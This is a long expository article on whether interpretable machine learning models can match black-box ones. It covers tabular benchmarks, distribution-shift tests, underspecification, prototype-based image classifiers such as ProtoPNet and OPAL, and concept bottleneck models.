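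Van der Ploeg, Austin and Steyerberg (2014), in *Modern Modelling Techniques Are Data Hungry*, measured how many cases each method needs. They copied the records of three groups of patients, with head and neck cancer, severe head injury and minor head injury, to make larger artificial populations. They then generated new outcomes and trained five methods on growing samples. They measured sample size in events per variable, the number of patients who had the outcome divided by the number of inputs. The AUC of logistic regression levelled off at roughly 20 to 50 events per variable. Random forests, neural networks and support vector machines were still unstable at more than 200, and scored noticeably better on their training data than on new patients.

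The best-known review of clinical prediction, *A Systematic Review Shows No Performance Benefit of Machine Learning over Logistic Regression for Clinical Prediction Models* (Christodoulou et al., 2019), collected 282 comparisons from 71 studies. In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, the average difference between machine learning and logistic regression was zero on a transformed AUC scale, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.18. For a model with an AUC of 0.75, that interval runs from about 0.71 to 0.78. In the other 137 comparisons, machine learning was ahead by an average of 0.34, which would raise an AUC of 0.75 to about 0.81. Much of the apparent advantage of black boxes in medicine may therefore have come from faulty testing.

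But the median study in the review had 1,250 patients and only eight events per predictor. In measurements by van der Ploeg and colleagues, even logistic regression needed more events per predictor than that to reach its best AUC, and a random forest needed far more. The review is therefore good evidence that black boxes gained little at the sample sizes then common in medicine, but weak evidence about a hospital network with a million records. It also predates pretrained networks, which have reduced the data a flexible model needs.

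### Results by dataset size

Erickson and colleagues published every method's score on each TabArena dataset, so we can compare the gaps on small and large datasets. Thirty of the datasets have yes-or-no outcomes. The table shows the median lead of LightGBM's boosted trees over logistic regression and over the EBM, with all three methods tuned and ensembled.

| Rows in the dataset | Number of datasets | LightGBM's lead over logistic regression | LightGBM's lead over the EBM |
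|---|---|---|---|
| 748 to 2,584 | 9 | 1.0 AUC points | 0.2 points |
| 3,751 to 12,684 | 12 | 2.7 points | 0.2 points |
| 19,158 to 150,000 | 9 | 2.4 points | 0.3 points |

Logistic regression falls further behind once tables have a few thousand rows, as the crossing-point argument predicts for a very simple class. The EBM's gap hardly grows, so its approximation error on typical yes-or-no problems seems to be small, at least compared with boosted trees. However, the larger tables are different datasets, not bigger samples of the smaller ones, so a difference between the groups could reflect their subject matter. Learning curves for an EBM and a black box on a single large table would be stronger evidence.

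The two largest tables show how much the gap depends on the problem at a given size. GiveMeSomeCredit has 150,000 rows and a noisy outcome, whether a borrower will run into financial distress. The EBM almost matched the best method there, with an AUC of 0.865 against 0.867, while logistic regression had 0.841. The other table has 129,880 rows, and its outcome, whether an airline passenger was satisfied with the flight, is much easier to predict. The EBM had an AUC of 0.986 on it and LightGBM 0.995, so the EBM ranked nearly three times as many pairs of passengers in the wrong order as LightGBM did.

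For numerical outcomes, the gap appears to grow with more data. On the five datasets with fewer than 1,600 rows, LightGBM's typical error was lower than the EBM's by a median of 2%. On the eight with between 5,742 and 53,940 rows, the median was 11%. The clearest case is a table of 45,730 protein structures, where LightGBM's error was 20% lower than the EBM's and the best method's was 31% lower. But LightGBM's largest advantage, 25%, was on one of the small tables, which has 1,503 wind-tunnel measurements of the sound from aircraft wings. Physical measurements contain little outcome noise, so a flexible model can benefit from them even when there are few.

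Pretraining has already changed the results on small tables. With its default settings, TabPFN v2 had a higher AUC than the tuned EBM on seven of the nine smallest yes-or-no datasets, and its median lead across all nine was 0.5 points. Newer versions stay ahead of boosted trees as tables grow, at least up to 100,000 training rows. Prior Labs reports separate results for TabArena's 36 smaller datasets, so the averages for the 15 larger ones can be calculated. TabPFN-3.5's error is about 10% lower than LightGBM's in both groups, by the same rough conversion from improvability as before.

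The ranking of the black-box models changes on still larger tables. *Beyond IID* (2026) presents the results of BeyondArena, whose 142 datasets have between 100 and a million training rows. On the 22 datasets with more than 100,000 rows, the foundation models TabICLv2 and TabPFN-3 performed far worse than tuned boosted trees and neural networks. TabPFN-3.5 has since narrowed that gap, but Prior Labs reports that tuned neural networks still lead on large tables.

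A separate benchmark, TabBench V2, suggests a lower boundary. *When trees still beat tabular foundation models*, a post by Mindful Modeler, describes a rule of thumb that the benchmark's developers derived from results on 189 classification tasks. The rule is to use boosted trees for yes-or-no problems with more than about 44,000 rows, and foundation models for smaller tables with few categorical columns. The boundary has been moving upwards. According to the same post, the advice in December 2025 would have been to use foundation models only for very small datasets.

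The strongest black box is therefore a pretrained network on small tables and often a model trained from scratch on very large ones. The range of table sizes in which simple models win by default has shrunk at both ends. It is less clear how well EBMs keep up beyond 150,000 rows, because TabArena has no larger tables and the only interpretable model in BeyondArena is linear or logistic regression.

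### Letting the readable model grow

Defenders of interpretable models can reply that more data supports a larger model, with more leaves, curves or pair terms, which lowers the approximation error. On GiveMeSomeCredit, for example, logistic regression has ten weights, one for each input. A single EBM has roughly 20 charts, because TabArena's settings allow about one pair term per input. The EBM recovered 2.4 of the 2.6 AUC points that separated logistic regression from the best method, and a credit officer could still study all of its charts in an afternoon.

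Billa and colleagues divided their datasets with numerical outcomes into thirds by number of rows, and found that symbolic regression ranked very well on the smallest third but ranked lower as samples grew. The formulas stayed short even on large datasets. More computing time did not help, so the researchers attributed the decline to the rule that selected the final formula, which penalises length and probably rejected terms that the larger samples could have supported. They found no consistent effect of sample size among classification methods.

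A fixed penalty limits decision trees in the same way. If GOSDT's penalty is 0.01 per leaf, an extra leaf must correct the predictions for at least 1% of the training cases to be worth adding. That means 10 cases out of 1,000 but 10,000 out of a million. A leaf that corrects 2,000 of the million almost certainly reflects a real pattern, yet GOSDT leaves it out. An analyst can lower the penalty as the data grow, but the reader then has a larger tree to follow.

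Trees quickly become unreadable as they get deeper. Billa and colleagues limited depth to six, which allows up to 64 leaves. A depth of ten would allow 1,024, too many for anyone to check as a whole. Polynomial regression has a similar problem. In the same benchmark, its formulas had many more terms than those of plain linear regression, including powers and products of inputs, which are harder to interpret than single weights.

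Additive models can grow further before they become hard to read, because each new chart can be studied separately. The protein data have nine inputs, and a patient specialist could still read a model that included all 36 pairs. But if the remaining error depends on three inputs at once, there are 84 possible combinations, and each needs a stack of heat maps. More data would help a program estimate those charts but would not make them easier to read.

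## Interpretable and black-box models under distribution shift

The comparisons so far tested models on cases like those in the training data. But models are often used on different cases, such as when a lender introduces a new product, a hospital changes its routine, or a company starts using a model in another country. Such a distribution shift could shrink, widen or reverse any accuracy gap those comparisons found between interpretable and black-box models.

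### Unfamiliar cases and broken correlations

Dimitriadis and colleagues use a distinction from an earlier benchmark, OoDBench+. In a diversity shift, new cases come from a region of the inputs that the training data did not cover, while the relation between inputs and outcome stays the same. For example, a lender that has made large loans only to people with high incomes might start offering them to people with low incomes. Its training data would include both low incomes and large loans, but never in the same case.

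In a correlation shift, an input that used to track the outcome no longer does. Suppose doctors at one hospital order a lactate blood test mainly for patients they are worried about. The order itself then predicts which patients will deteriorate. At a second hospital, which tests everyone on arrival, the order doesn't help identify those patients.

Real shifts often mix the two, and the outcome may also become more or less common.

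### Two expectations about the gap

One reason to expect interpretable models to do better is that they may extrapolate more gently. An additive model without pair terms has one curve for income and one for loan size, and the lender has plenty of data for both. Suppose that a small loan to someone with a high income has log odds of default of −3, that a large loan adds 0.5 and that a low income adds 1. For a large loan to someone with a low income, the new combination, the model predicts log odds of −1.5, or a risk of 18%. A decision tree that splits on income first has only small loans in its low-income branch, so it cannot split that branch by loan size and gives the new customers the same 12% risk as low-income borrowers with small loans.

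Dimitriadis and colleagues make the general argument that a gap in the data across all columns often disappears when a model uses only one or two columns at a time.

Smoothness may help too. If the training data contain houses below 1,500 square feet and above 2,500 but none in between, a spline joins the two groups with a smooth curve. A tree jumps from one price level to another somewhere in the gap. An EBM's curves have steps, so it has the advantage of being additive but not that of being smooth.

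Flexible models might instead learn more of the true relation and so remain more accurate. If default depends on the ratio of the loan to income, the true risk for the new customers might be 40%, and the additive model's estimate of 18% would be far too low. A model that had learned the ratio's effect from existing borrowers would do better.

Interpretable models may have another advantage that does not depend on extrapolation. A person who reads the hospital's model may notice the lactate order and remove it before a second hospital uses the model.

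People who call interpretable models "more robust" may therefore mean that their accuracy drops less, that they are more accurate after the shift, or that people can more easily find their faults. Invented figures show how the first two can come apart:

| Model | Accuracy before the shift | Accuracy after | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small tree | 78% | 75% | 3 points |
| Boosted trees | 84% | 77% | 7 points |

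The small tree loses less accuracy under the shift, but the boosted trees are still more accurate. A small loss doesn't show that a model is accurate, since a model that gives everyone the same random guess loses nothing.

### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, explain why ordinary test scores are not enough to judge how models will perform under distribution shift. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on test data from the same source as the training data. When they trained copies of neural networks that differed only in their random starting points, the copies had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test cases but differed much more on stress tests, such as eye photographs from a type of camera missing from the training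 data.

The same problem affects a Rashomon set. Suppose 20% of patients deteriorate and the hospital has two simple rules, one that flags patients who breathe fast and one that flags patients with a lactate order. At the first hospital, each rule is correct for 85% of patients, so both are in the Rashomon set. At the second hospital, the breathing rule may still be correct for 85%. But every patient there has a lactate order, so the lactate rule flags everyone and is correct only for the 20% who deteriorate. Each rule uses one variable, so a preference for simple models would not have separated them.

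Membership in the Rashomon set does give some information about a model's accuracy after a shift if the shift has a known limit. For example, if two models disagree on 2% of the old cases and no kind of case becomes more than five times as common, they can disagree on at most 10% of the new cases, so their accuracies differ by at most ten percentage points. A diversity shift has no such limit, because the training data contain no cases from the new region. Without an assumption about the shift, accuracy on familiar cases therefore cannot be used to predict accuracy afterwards, for either simple or complex models.

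### Holes in 40 datasets

Dimitriadis and colleagues provide the most direct comparison with their model, CoGA²M, which adds up values from a curve for each input and a chart for every pair of inputs. It builds each curve from straight and curved splines at three levels of detail. On TALENT, a benchmark of 300 tabular datasets, it ranked 11th at predicting numerical outcomes and 7th at predicting categories among about 30 methods, without tuning. But it is interpretable only by a lenient standard, since a dataset with 15 inputs produces 105 pair charts.

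For the shift test, the researchers used 40 datasets with numerical inputs and outcomes, and had a program search each one for a region that was hard to predict from the rest:

1. The program picks a connected region inside the range of the data and removes its cases from the training set.
2. A simple learner trains on what remains and predicts the removed cases. For 28 datasets it was nearest neighbours, and for 12 it was a smoother method, support vector regression.
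3. An evolutionary algorithm adjusts the region to make the learner's predictions worse, and the cycle repeats.

The researchers kept the hardest splits for each dataset. They then trained CoGA²M and LightGBM's boosted trees on both the original random splits and the hard ones. They measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than the average outcome, and negative for anything worse. Five datasets show how widely the results varied:

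| Dataset | CoGA²M, random split | CoGA²M, hard split | LightGBM, random split | LightGBM, hard split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US interest rates | 0.995 | 0.904 | 0.992 | −0.275 |
| Concrete strength | 0.934 | 0.750 | 0.909 | 0.478 |
| Robot arm | 0.611 | 0.119 | 0.824 | 0.474 |
| Temperature forecasts | 0.924 | 0.111 | 0.933 | 0.748 |
| Computer activity | 0.977 | −231.8 | 0.979 | −5.5 |

LightGBM performed better on the robot-arm data both before and after the shift, which is consistent with the case for flexible models. The outcome depends on many joint angles at once, and single-feature curves and pairwise interactions cannot fully represent that dependence.

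The main analysis covers 22 of the 40 datasets. It excludes those on which both models failed after the shift, both did very well after it, or neither did well before it. On these 22, CoGA²M's R² fell by 0.247 less than LightGBM's on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.048 to 0.488. A bootstrap test, which recalculates the average on random resamples of the datasets, gave p = 0.006, and a t-test gave p = 0.023.

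A few datasets inflate the average difference, and the median is only about 0.12. The largest difference, 2.12, is for laptop prices, where both models had a negative R² after the shift. The researchers' own rule should have excluded that dataset. Without it, the average difference falls to 0.16 and the t-test gives p ≈ 0.03. The direction of the result is more certain than its size, because CoGA²M had the smaller drop on 18 of the 22 datasets.

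The exclusions matter more, because including two of the excluded datasets would reverse the average result. Both are versions of the same computer-activity records, and on both, CoGA²M's accuracy collapsed far more than LightGBM's. An R² of −231.8 means that its squared error was over 230 times that of predicting the average outcome. Neither model was reliable on these datasets, so leaving them out is defensible in a comparison of useful predictions. But CoGA²M's collapse is evidence against the idea that smooth models always degrade gradually.

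The evidence that CoGA²M is more accurate after the shift is also weaker than the evidence that its accuracy drops less. CoGA²M had the higher R² on 16 of the 22 datasets after the shift, but it already led on 15 before the shift. Its median R² fell from 0.89 to 0.63, while LightGBM's fell from 0.87 to 0.48. Across all 40 datasets, the two models were nearly even on the hard splits, with CoGA²M ahead on 22 and LightGBM on 18.

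The test involved only one black box and one kind of shift. The regions were inside the range of the data, so the models had to predict within gaps rather than beyond the largest or smallest values. The search used nearest neighbours to choose most of the regions. That method predicts from nearby cases, much as a tree does, so the search may have favoured regions especially hard for trees. Dimitriadis and colleagues found that the choice of learner affected which datasets the search could make hard. They left correlation shifts, categorical inputs and yes-or-no outcomes to future work, and did not test an EBM, which might do worse in the gaps because its curves are stepped.

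### Missing outcomes and real shifts

Billa and colleagues included a test of distribution shift in their benchmark of interpretable methods. For numerical outcomes, they removed a quarter of the outcome range from the training data and tested the models on that quarter. For example, a model of house prices might be trained without the most expensive quarter of houses and then tested on them.

EBMs, symbolic regression and IGANN stayed at the top of the ranking. Polynomial regression and decision trees fell, while linear regression with a penalty that removes inputs was steadier. A tree predicts the average outcome of the training cases in a leaf, so it can never predict a price higher than the highest in its training data. Polynomials have the opposite weakness, because their squares and products can grow very quickly outside the range of the training data.

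The benchmark therefore shows that some interpretable models are more robust to a shift than others, and that being simple does not by itself make a model robust. A single small tree is easier to follow than an EBM with dozens of charts, but its performance fell more. Billa and colleagues tested no black-box models, so their results cannot show whether boosted trees or neural networks would have done better.

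For yes-or-no outcomes, they changed the share of positive cases in the test data by up to a factor of two. As in the tests without a shift, the methods' rankings overlapped too much to separate them. The test was also mild, because it changed how common the outcome was but did not deliberately break any link between an input and the outcome.

An older benchmark, TableShift (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023), used shifts in real records. In its 15 yes-or-no tasks, the test cases came, for example, from regions or schools missing from the training data. Methods that were more accurate on familiar cases were generally also more accurate on shifted ones, and the relationship was roughly linear. Training methods designed for robustness reduced the drop in accuracy under shift, but they also reduced accuracy on familiar cases.

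This pattern supports the view that the more accurate model usually keeps its lead, and shows that a smaller drop in accuracy can be a poor reason to choose a model. But as Dimitriadis and colleagues point out, TableShift focused on deep networks and general robustness methods, and did not examine whether additive models behave differently. It also predates current tabular foundation models.

### New groups and later dates

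*Beyond IID* covers more recent methods. Of BeyondArena's 142 datasets, 103 use random splits, 21 use temporal splits and 18 use grouped splits. In a temporal split, every test case is later than the training cases. In a grouped split, all cases from one source, such as a hospital or customer, are in either the training set or the test set, so the model is tested on sources that are not in the training data.

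The right train-test split depends on the purpose. An investigator looking for fraud among past transactions can use a random split, because the suspicious cases come from the same period as the known ones, but a bank that wants to block fraud in new transactions needs a temporal split.

How the data is split can greatly change the results. The musk dataset describes the shapes that molecules can take, with several shapes for each molecule. When the researchers split the rows at random, shapes of the same molecule appeared in both the training and test data, and almost every model they tried had zero error. When they held out whole molecules, the models made errors and their ranking changed considerably.

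The foundation model TabICLv2 had the best average rank among the original 11 models on random splits, but RealMLP, a neural network trained on each table, ranked best on temporal and grouped splits. Much of the foundation models' apparent weakness on temporal data came from the size of those tables. In an analysis that controlled for size and other features, temporal splits had no clear effect on the best foundation model's rank, but grouped splits still lowered it by about 6 places out of 28. Prior Labs reports that its newer TabPFN-3.5 matches the best conventional models on both kinds of split for tables of up to 100,000 rows.

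BeyondArena cannot show how well the best interpretable models perform on new groups or later dates, because linear or logistic regression was still the only interpretable model in its ranking in October 2026. The ranking had 41 entries by then, all of which Cheng and colleagues reproduce.

Linear models come closer to boosted trees on BeyondArena than on TabArena, which uses only random splits. Going by the Elo ratings, LightGBM should beat them on about 80% of BeyondArena's datasets and 92% of TabArena's. By the same rough conversion from improvability as before, its error is about 14% lower than theirs on BeyondArena and 20% lower on TabArena. Distribution shift could explain the smaller gap if it hurts flexible models more, but so could other differences between the benchmarks. More than a third of BeyondArena's datasets have 1,000 training rows or fewer, where simple models tend to do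 relatively well, and most of its datasets use random splits, as TabArena's do.

On a large grouped dataset from an American Express competition to predict which customers will default, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.942, compared with 0.946 for the best method and 0.937 for TabICLv2. The 0.4-point gap to the best method is small, but the new customers may closely resemble the old ones, so the split may not involve much shift. The researchers also summarised each customer's records in 50 generated numbers before training, which makes the logistic regression hard to interpret.

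### Finding a fault before the shift

None of these benchmarks measured whether people could spot a problem in advance. The evidence that they can comes mainly from cases such as the asthma term in the pneumonia model and the neutral cables in Con Edison's manhole data. In both, an input reflected how people had acted, and its relationship with the outcome could have changed if they began acting differently.

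These cases show that experts can catch a bad input, but they don't show how often experts miss one. Seeing the weights did not help members of the public in the apartment-pricing experiments, and specialists can also miss a bad input if they lack the relevant knowledge. A doctor who sees that a lactate order raises the predicted risk might find this reasonable, since doctors do order the test for patients they are worried about. To see the problem, the doctor would have to know that another hospital tests every patient, so an order there does not indicate higher risk.

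Analysts can also look for such inputs in a black box, for example with Breiman's scrambling test. The test may miss an input whose information also appears in other columns, but additive models can hide effects among correlated inputs too. The clearer advantage of an additive model is that a doctor can delete one term and see exactly how every prediction changes.

Additive models can also show some gaps in the training data. Dimitriadis and colleagues draw a histogram of the training cases behind each curve and mark the cases on each pair chart. In their model of concrete strength, the curve for superplasticizer, one of the ingredients, bends sharply over a range with no training cases, so an engineer who sees the chart has reason to distrust predictions there. The charts cannot show every gap because each covers at most two features, and a combination of three familiar values may still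 be new.

A tabular foundation model gives no such warning by default. Cheng and colleagues caution that its predictions can silently get worse if the labelled rows it reads as context come from a different distribution. But whether or not its model is interpretable, a bank can use a separate program to compare each application with past ones and send the unusual cases to a loan officer.

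## Image classifiers built from prototypes and concepts

The tests so far used tables with named columns. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, and the same pixel may show a beak in one photograph and sky in the next, so a curve or rule for that pixel would not help a reader. An interpretable image classifier has to use features learned by a neural network and make them understandable. Prototype networks compare parts of a picture with parts of stored examples. Concept bottleneck models first predict named attributes, such as wing colour, and then use them to predict the class.

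The Rashomon argument is weaker for images than for tabular data, because it depends on noisy outcomes and, as Rudin points out, image labels contain little noise. The case for interpretable image classifiers therefore rests on direct measurements of their accuracy.

### How ProtoPNet classifies a bird

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced ProtoPNet, short for prototypical part network. Rudin helped develop it, and most later prototype models build on it. The main test was CUB-200-2011, a standard collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Once trained, ProtoPNet classifies a photograph in four steps:

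1. An ordinary image network, the backbone, converts the photograph into a feature map, which is a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell holds a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers that describe that part of the picture.
2. The program compares every cell with 2,000 prototypes, ten for each species. A prototype is a list of numbers of the same length. If d is the distance between the two lists, their similarity is ln((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.
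3. For each prototype, the program keeps only the highest similarity among the 49 cells.
4. It multiplies these similarities by weights and adds them up to give a total for each species. The species with the highest total is the prediction.

A squared distance of 1 gives a similarity of about 0.7, and a squared distance of 0.01 gives about 4.6. In one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head had a similarity of 6.5 to a stored woodpecker head, and the wing had a similarity of 4.4 to a stored wing.

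Training first adjusts the backbone and the prototypes so that each photograph has a cell close to a prototype of its own species and no cell close to those of other species. The program then replaces each prototype with the nearest cell from a training photograph of the same species. This step, called projection, lets the program show a person a patch of a real photograph for every prototype. Chen and colleagues prove that projection does not change a confident correct prediction if the prototypes move only slightly. Finally, the program readjusts the weights, pushing towards zero those that make a resemblance to one species evidence against another.

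A person can follow ProtoPNet's last two steps much as they would a scoring system, but the backbone is still a black box with millions of weights. ProtoPNet therefore counts as interpretable only if people can judge the similarities by looking at the patches.

### Accuracy with and without prototypes

Chen and colleagues trained six backbones with and without prototypes on photographs cropped to the bird:

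| Backbone | Accuracy without prototypes | Accuracy of ProtoPNet | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 74.6% | 76.1% | +1.5 points |
| VGG-19 | 75.1% | 78.0% | +2.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.3% | 79.2% | −3.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 81.5% | 78.0% | −3.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.5% | 80.2% | −0.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 82.2% | 80.1% | −2.1 |

Prototypes raised accuracy for the two weakest backbones and lowered it for the other four. The best ProtoPNet was about two points less accurate than the best ordinary network. Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, but a fair comparison would combine three ordinary networks in the same way. The combined model also has 30 prototypes per species for a person to check.

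Willard, Mokel and colleagues (2024), in *This Looks Better than That*, suspected that later gains in accuracy came from better tuning rather than better designs. Their system, ProtoPNeXt, replaced the distance in step 2 with cosine similarity, which compares the direction of two lists of numbers and ignores their length. A program then searched for good training settings. With a ResNet-50 backbone and uncropped photographs, the resulting model was 86.4% accurate, the same as a more elaborate successor of ProtoPNet. The original ProtoPNet had reached 81.1% and the ordinary network 78.7%. Willard and colleagues also report 87.0%, but they selected that model by its score on the test photographs, which inflates the figure.

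The prototypes probably don't explain the lead of almost eight points over the ordinary network, because the search tuned only prototype models. With a ResNet-34 backbone, the tuned prototype model was 74.4% accurate and the ordinary network was 76.0% accurate. The ResNet-50 backbone also benefited from earlier training on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs.

The same search produced many networks that were about equally accurate but had prototypes of very different quality. Willard and colleagues scored quality by how few prototypes a model used, how consistently each one matched the same body part, and how little the matches changed when random noise was added to a picture. When they included this score in the search along with accuracy, it rose from 67.6 to 81.4 out of 100, while accuracy fell from 86.4% to 86.2%. The resulting model had 253 prototypes instead of 2,000.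 A Rashomon set can be useful for images too, even though the labels contain little noise.

Some more recent models lose no accuracy relative to the same backbone. In *OPAL*, Carretero, Angulo and colleagues (2026) compared several such models with ConvNeXt-Tiny, an ordinary network that was 84.2% accurate on the bird data. PIP-Net, which trains its prototypes to match the same kind of patch in different pictures, reached 84.3% with that backbone. MCPNet reached 83.5% and LucidPPN 81.5%. The OPAL model reached 85.6%. It gives each species five slots, makes all the slots compete for each location in the picture, and keeps only the location where each slot responds most strongly.

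Across nine backbones and five sets of photographs, OPAL matched or beat the ordinary network in 39 of 45 comparisons. However, the ordinary networks may have been poorly tuned, since the largest ConvNeXt was less accurate on birds than the smallest. A fairer comparison is with a version of OPAL that lacks the competition and the single-location rule, and so cannot point to specific patches. That version averaged 90.1% accuracy over the five sets and the full model averaged 90.3%, so pointing to patches does not seem to have reduced OPAL's accuracy.

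### The gap to the strongest classifiers

Comparing models with and without prototypes on the same backbone shows how much accuracy a given network loses by using them. Someone choosing a classifier may care more about how prototype models compare with the most accurate model of any kind, and that comparison is less favourable to prototypes.

*Beyond Frequency* (2025) reports 92.7% accuracy on the bird data for SCOPE, an unrestricted classifier. General-purpose networks are less accurate. *Supervised Dimensionality Reduction Revisited* (2026) reports 87.7% for a classifier that used features from DINOv2, a vision network the researchers did not retrain on birds. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026) reports 86.3% for a fine-tuned version of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures.

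| Model | Type | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SCOPE | Unrestricted | 92.7% |
| DINOv2 features | Unrestricted | 87.7% |
| OPAL with EfficientNet-V2 L | Prototypes | 86.9% |
| ProtoPNeXt with ResNet-50 | Prototypes | 86.4% |
| Fine-tuned LLaVA | Unrestricted | 86.3% |
| PIP-Net with ConvNeXt-Tiny | Prototypes | 84.3% |

The studies used different training procedures, so accuracy differences of about one percentage point mean little. SCOPE's lead over OPAL is much larger, at almost six points, and OPAL makes about 80% more mistakes.

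Some of that gap may come from the backbone. SCOPE builds on a transformer, a newer type of network, and Carretero and colleagues have not yet adapted OPAL to transformers. A prototype model with a stronger backbone might catch up, but until someone builds one, a user who needs prototypes loses those six points.

### Similarities that people do not see

ProtoPNet's explanations make sense only if image patches that the network represents with similar numbers also look similar to people. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) ran two experiments in which such patches did not look similar.

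In the first, a program changed the pixels of correctly classified photographs by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, too little for a person to notice. It chose the changes so that a prototype would match a different part of the picture. In one case, a prototype of a bird's head came to match the bird's stomach more strongly than it had matched the head. The program moved at least one of the five strongest matches in this way on 99.5% of 200 photographs with one backbone and 93% with another.

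In the second experiment, which involved a more ordinary fault, the researchers saved the photographs of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files and trained ProtoPNets on the mixture. The networks were 80% to 82% accurate on test photographs with the same compression pattern, but only 45% to 50% on the originals. They had evidently learned to use the compression marks, but their explanations showed only patches of birds.

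Hoffmann and colleagues present these results as a warning and do not dispute that prototypes are generally useful. Ordinary networks have the same weaknesses, but they do not show users pictures that could falsely reassure them. The JPEG result matters more in practice than the tampering result, since hospitals use different scanners and few people have a motive to tamper with bird photographs. The JPEG problem is also easier to fix. When the researchers compressed a random half of the training pictures from all species, accuracy on the originals was 76% to 78%, at most about two points lower than with normal training. The similarities also became more stable, though not completely. Training the networks to resist tampering cut the program's success rate to 34% and 27%, but it also lowered accuracy by about 20 points.

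In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested whether such explanations help people judge predictions. They recruited 50 people online for each test. People who saw ProtoPNet's matches believed 73% of its correct predictions, but also 54% of its wrong ones. As in the apartment-pricing experiments with tabular data, seeing how the model worked did little to help people notice its mistakes.

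In a harder test, people saw explanations for four possible species, without names, and had to pick the correct one. On photographs that ProtoPNet had classified correctly, they succeeded 54.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. People who saw heatmaps from GradCAM, a post hoc method that highlights influential regions of a picture, succeeded 71.2% of the time. Their success rate fell to 26.4% on photographs that the ordinary network explained by the heatmaps had misclassified. Kim and colleagues did not test people on photographs that ProtoPNet had misclassified. They found that people's ratings of how alike two patches looked were not significantly related to ProtoPNet's similarity scores.

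*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes the design of these tests. HIVE hid the similarity scores and sorted the prototypes by class, so participants did not see the model's actual process. Participants also had to give fine-grained ratings of a vague quality, which people rate inconsistently. These complaints are reasonable, but Kim and colleagues had simplified the explanations after pilot studies. A full ProtoPNet explanation for one species has ten prototypes with their source photographs, heatmaps, scores and weights, which may be too much for untrained people. Bird experts might do better with either version.

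People still valued the explanations. Before switching to a model without them, participants wanted it to be on average 6.2 points more accurate for low-risk tasks, such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones, such as driving. The gap between OPAL and SCOPE is therefore close to the most accuracy they would give up for bird identification. Misplaced trust may partly explain their preference, since they also believed many wrong predictions.

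### Matches in the wrong place

Parts of the image outside the patch that ProtoPNet highlights may also contribute to the match. After many layers, a cell of the feature map can contain information from well outside the area of the image it corresponds to. A prototype displayed as a bird's head could therefore respond partly to a wing or a branch.

*Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) processes each part of the object in isolation, so the rest of the picture cannot affect how well that part matches a prototype. One of its prototypes captures the red shoulder patch of the red-winged blackbird. The division into parts is less tidy for other objects. On aircraft, for example, one part usually contained the fuselage, the wings and some of the surrounding sky.

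A patch also does not show which of its properties, such as colour or shape, matter. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds a method that explains what each prototype captures. This information is useful, but a model that needs it is not fully interpretable on its own.

Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) applied ProtoPNet to mammograms to classify the edge of a mass as sharply defined, blurred or spiky, which helps radiologists judge whether the mass is cancerous. ProtoPNet was accurate but relied on regions with no medical relevance. Their own model, IAIA-BL, adds a penalty during training for prototype matches outside the mass. A radiologist also marked the relevant part of the edge on 30 images, and the training penalised matches elsewhere on those images.

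| Model | AUC for type of edge | Share of strongest response inside the mass |
|---|---|---|
| IAIA-BL | 0.951 | 94% |
| ProtoPNet | 0.911 | 51% |
| VGG-16, an ordinary network | 0.947 | 45% or 53%, depending on the post hoc heatmap |

The penalty solved most of the problem without a measurable loss of accuracy. But the test set had only 78 images, so a real difference of a few points could have gone unnoticed. VGG-16 is also an old network, although the researchers gave it an advantage by choosing the training stage where it did best on the test images. They left out masses with obscured edges, about half of the original 1,136, so the results do not apply to those.

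On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between IAIA-BL and the radiologist who had labelled the edges was 0.74, compared with 0.48 to 0.65 between radiologists in earlier studies. IAIA-BL had an advantage in this comparison because it had learned from that radiologist's labels. The low agreement between radiologists shows that labels in medical imaging can be much noisier than the names of bird species.

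### Concept bottlenecks

IAIA-BL estimates the risk of cancer using only its three scores for the type of edge, so its last stage is a small concept bottleneck model. On 75 test images, it had an AUC of 0.84 for cancer, while a VGG-16 that could use the whole image had 0.87. Radiologists who estimated the risk themselves had 0.91, with more information about the patients but on ordinary monitors. The gap of 0.03 between the models may be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for IAIA-BL runs from 0.74 to 0.94. Some gap is to be expected, however, because IAIA-BL ignores signs of cancer other than the edge. VGG-16 might also have used the density of healthy tissue as a clue to the patient's age.

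In a typical concept bottleneck model for birds, a network predicts the probability of each attribute on a list, and a simple second stage, such as a weighted sum, predicts the species from those probabilities. A birdwatcher who sees that the network has misclassified a brown wing as black can correct that value and get a new prediction. If the probabilities carry only information about the listed attributes, the model's accuracy depends on which attributes are listed. Such a model can only guess between two equally common species that share every listed attribute.

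Many concept bottleneck models do better than that because of concept leakage, which means that the predicted concepts carry information that the true concepts do not. Suppose that both species have black wings, but the network tends to give a probability of 0.97 for one and 0.91 for the other. The second stage can use this difference to separate them. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as

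leakage = max(model's accuracy − best accuracy possible with the true concepts, 0)

If the model is right for 80% of these birds, its leakage is 80% − 50% = 30 percentage points. When a birdwatcher confirms that a wing is black and changes the value to 1, the change removes the hidden signal and may make the prediction worse. The accuracy of a leaky model therefore overstates how well anyone could predict from the concepts as people understand them.

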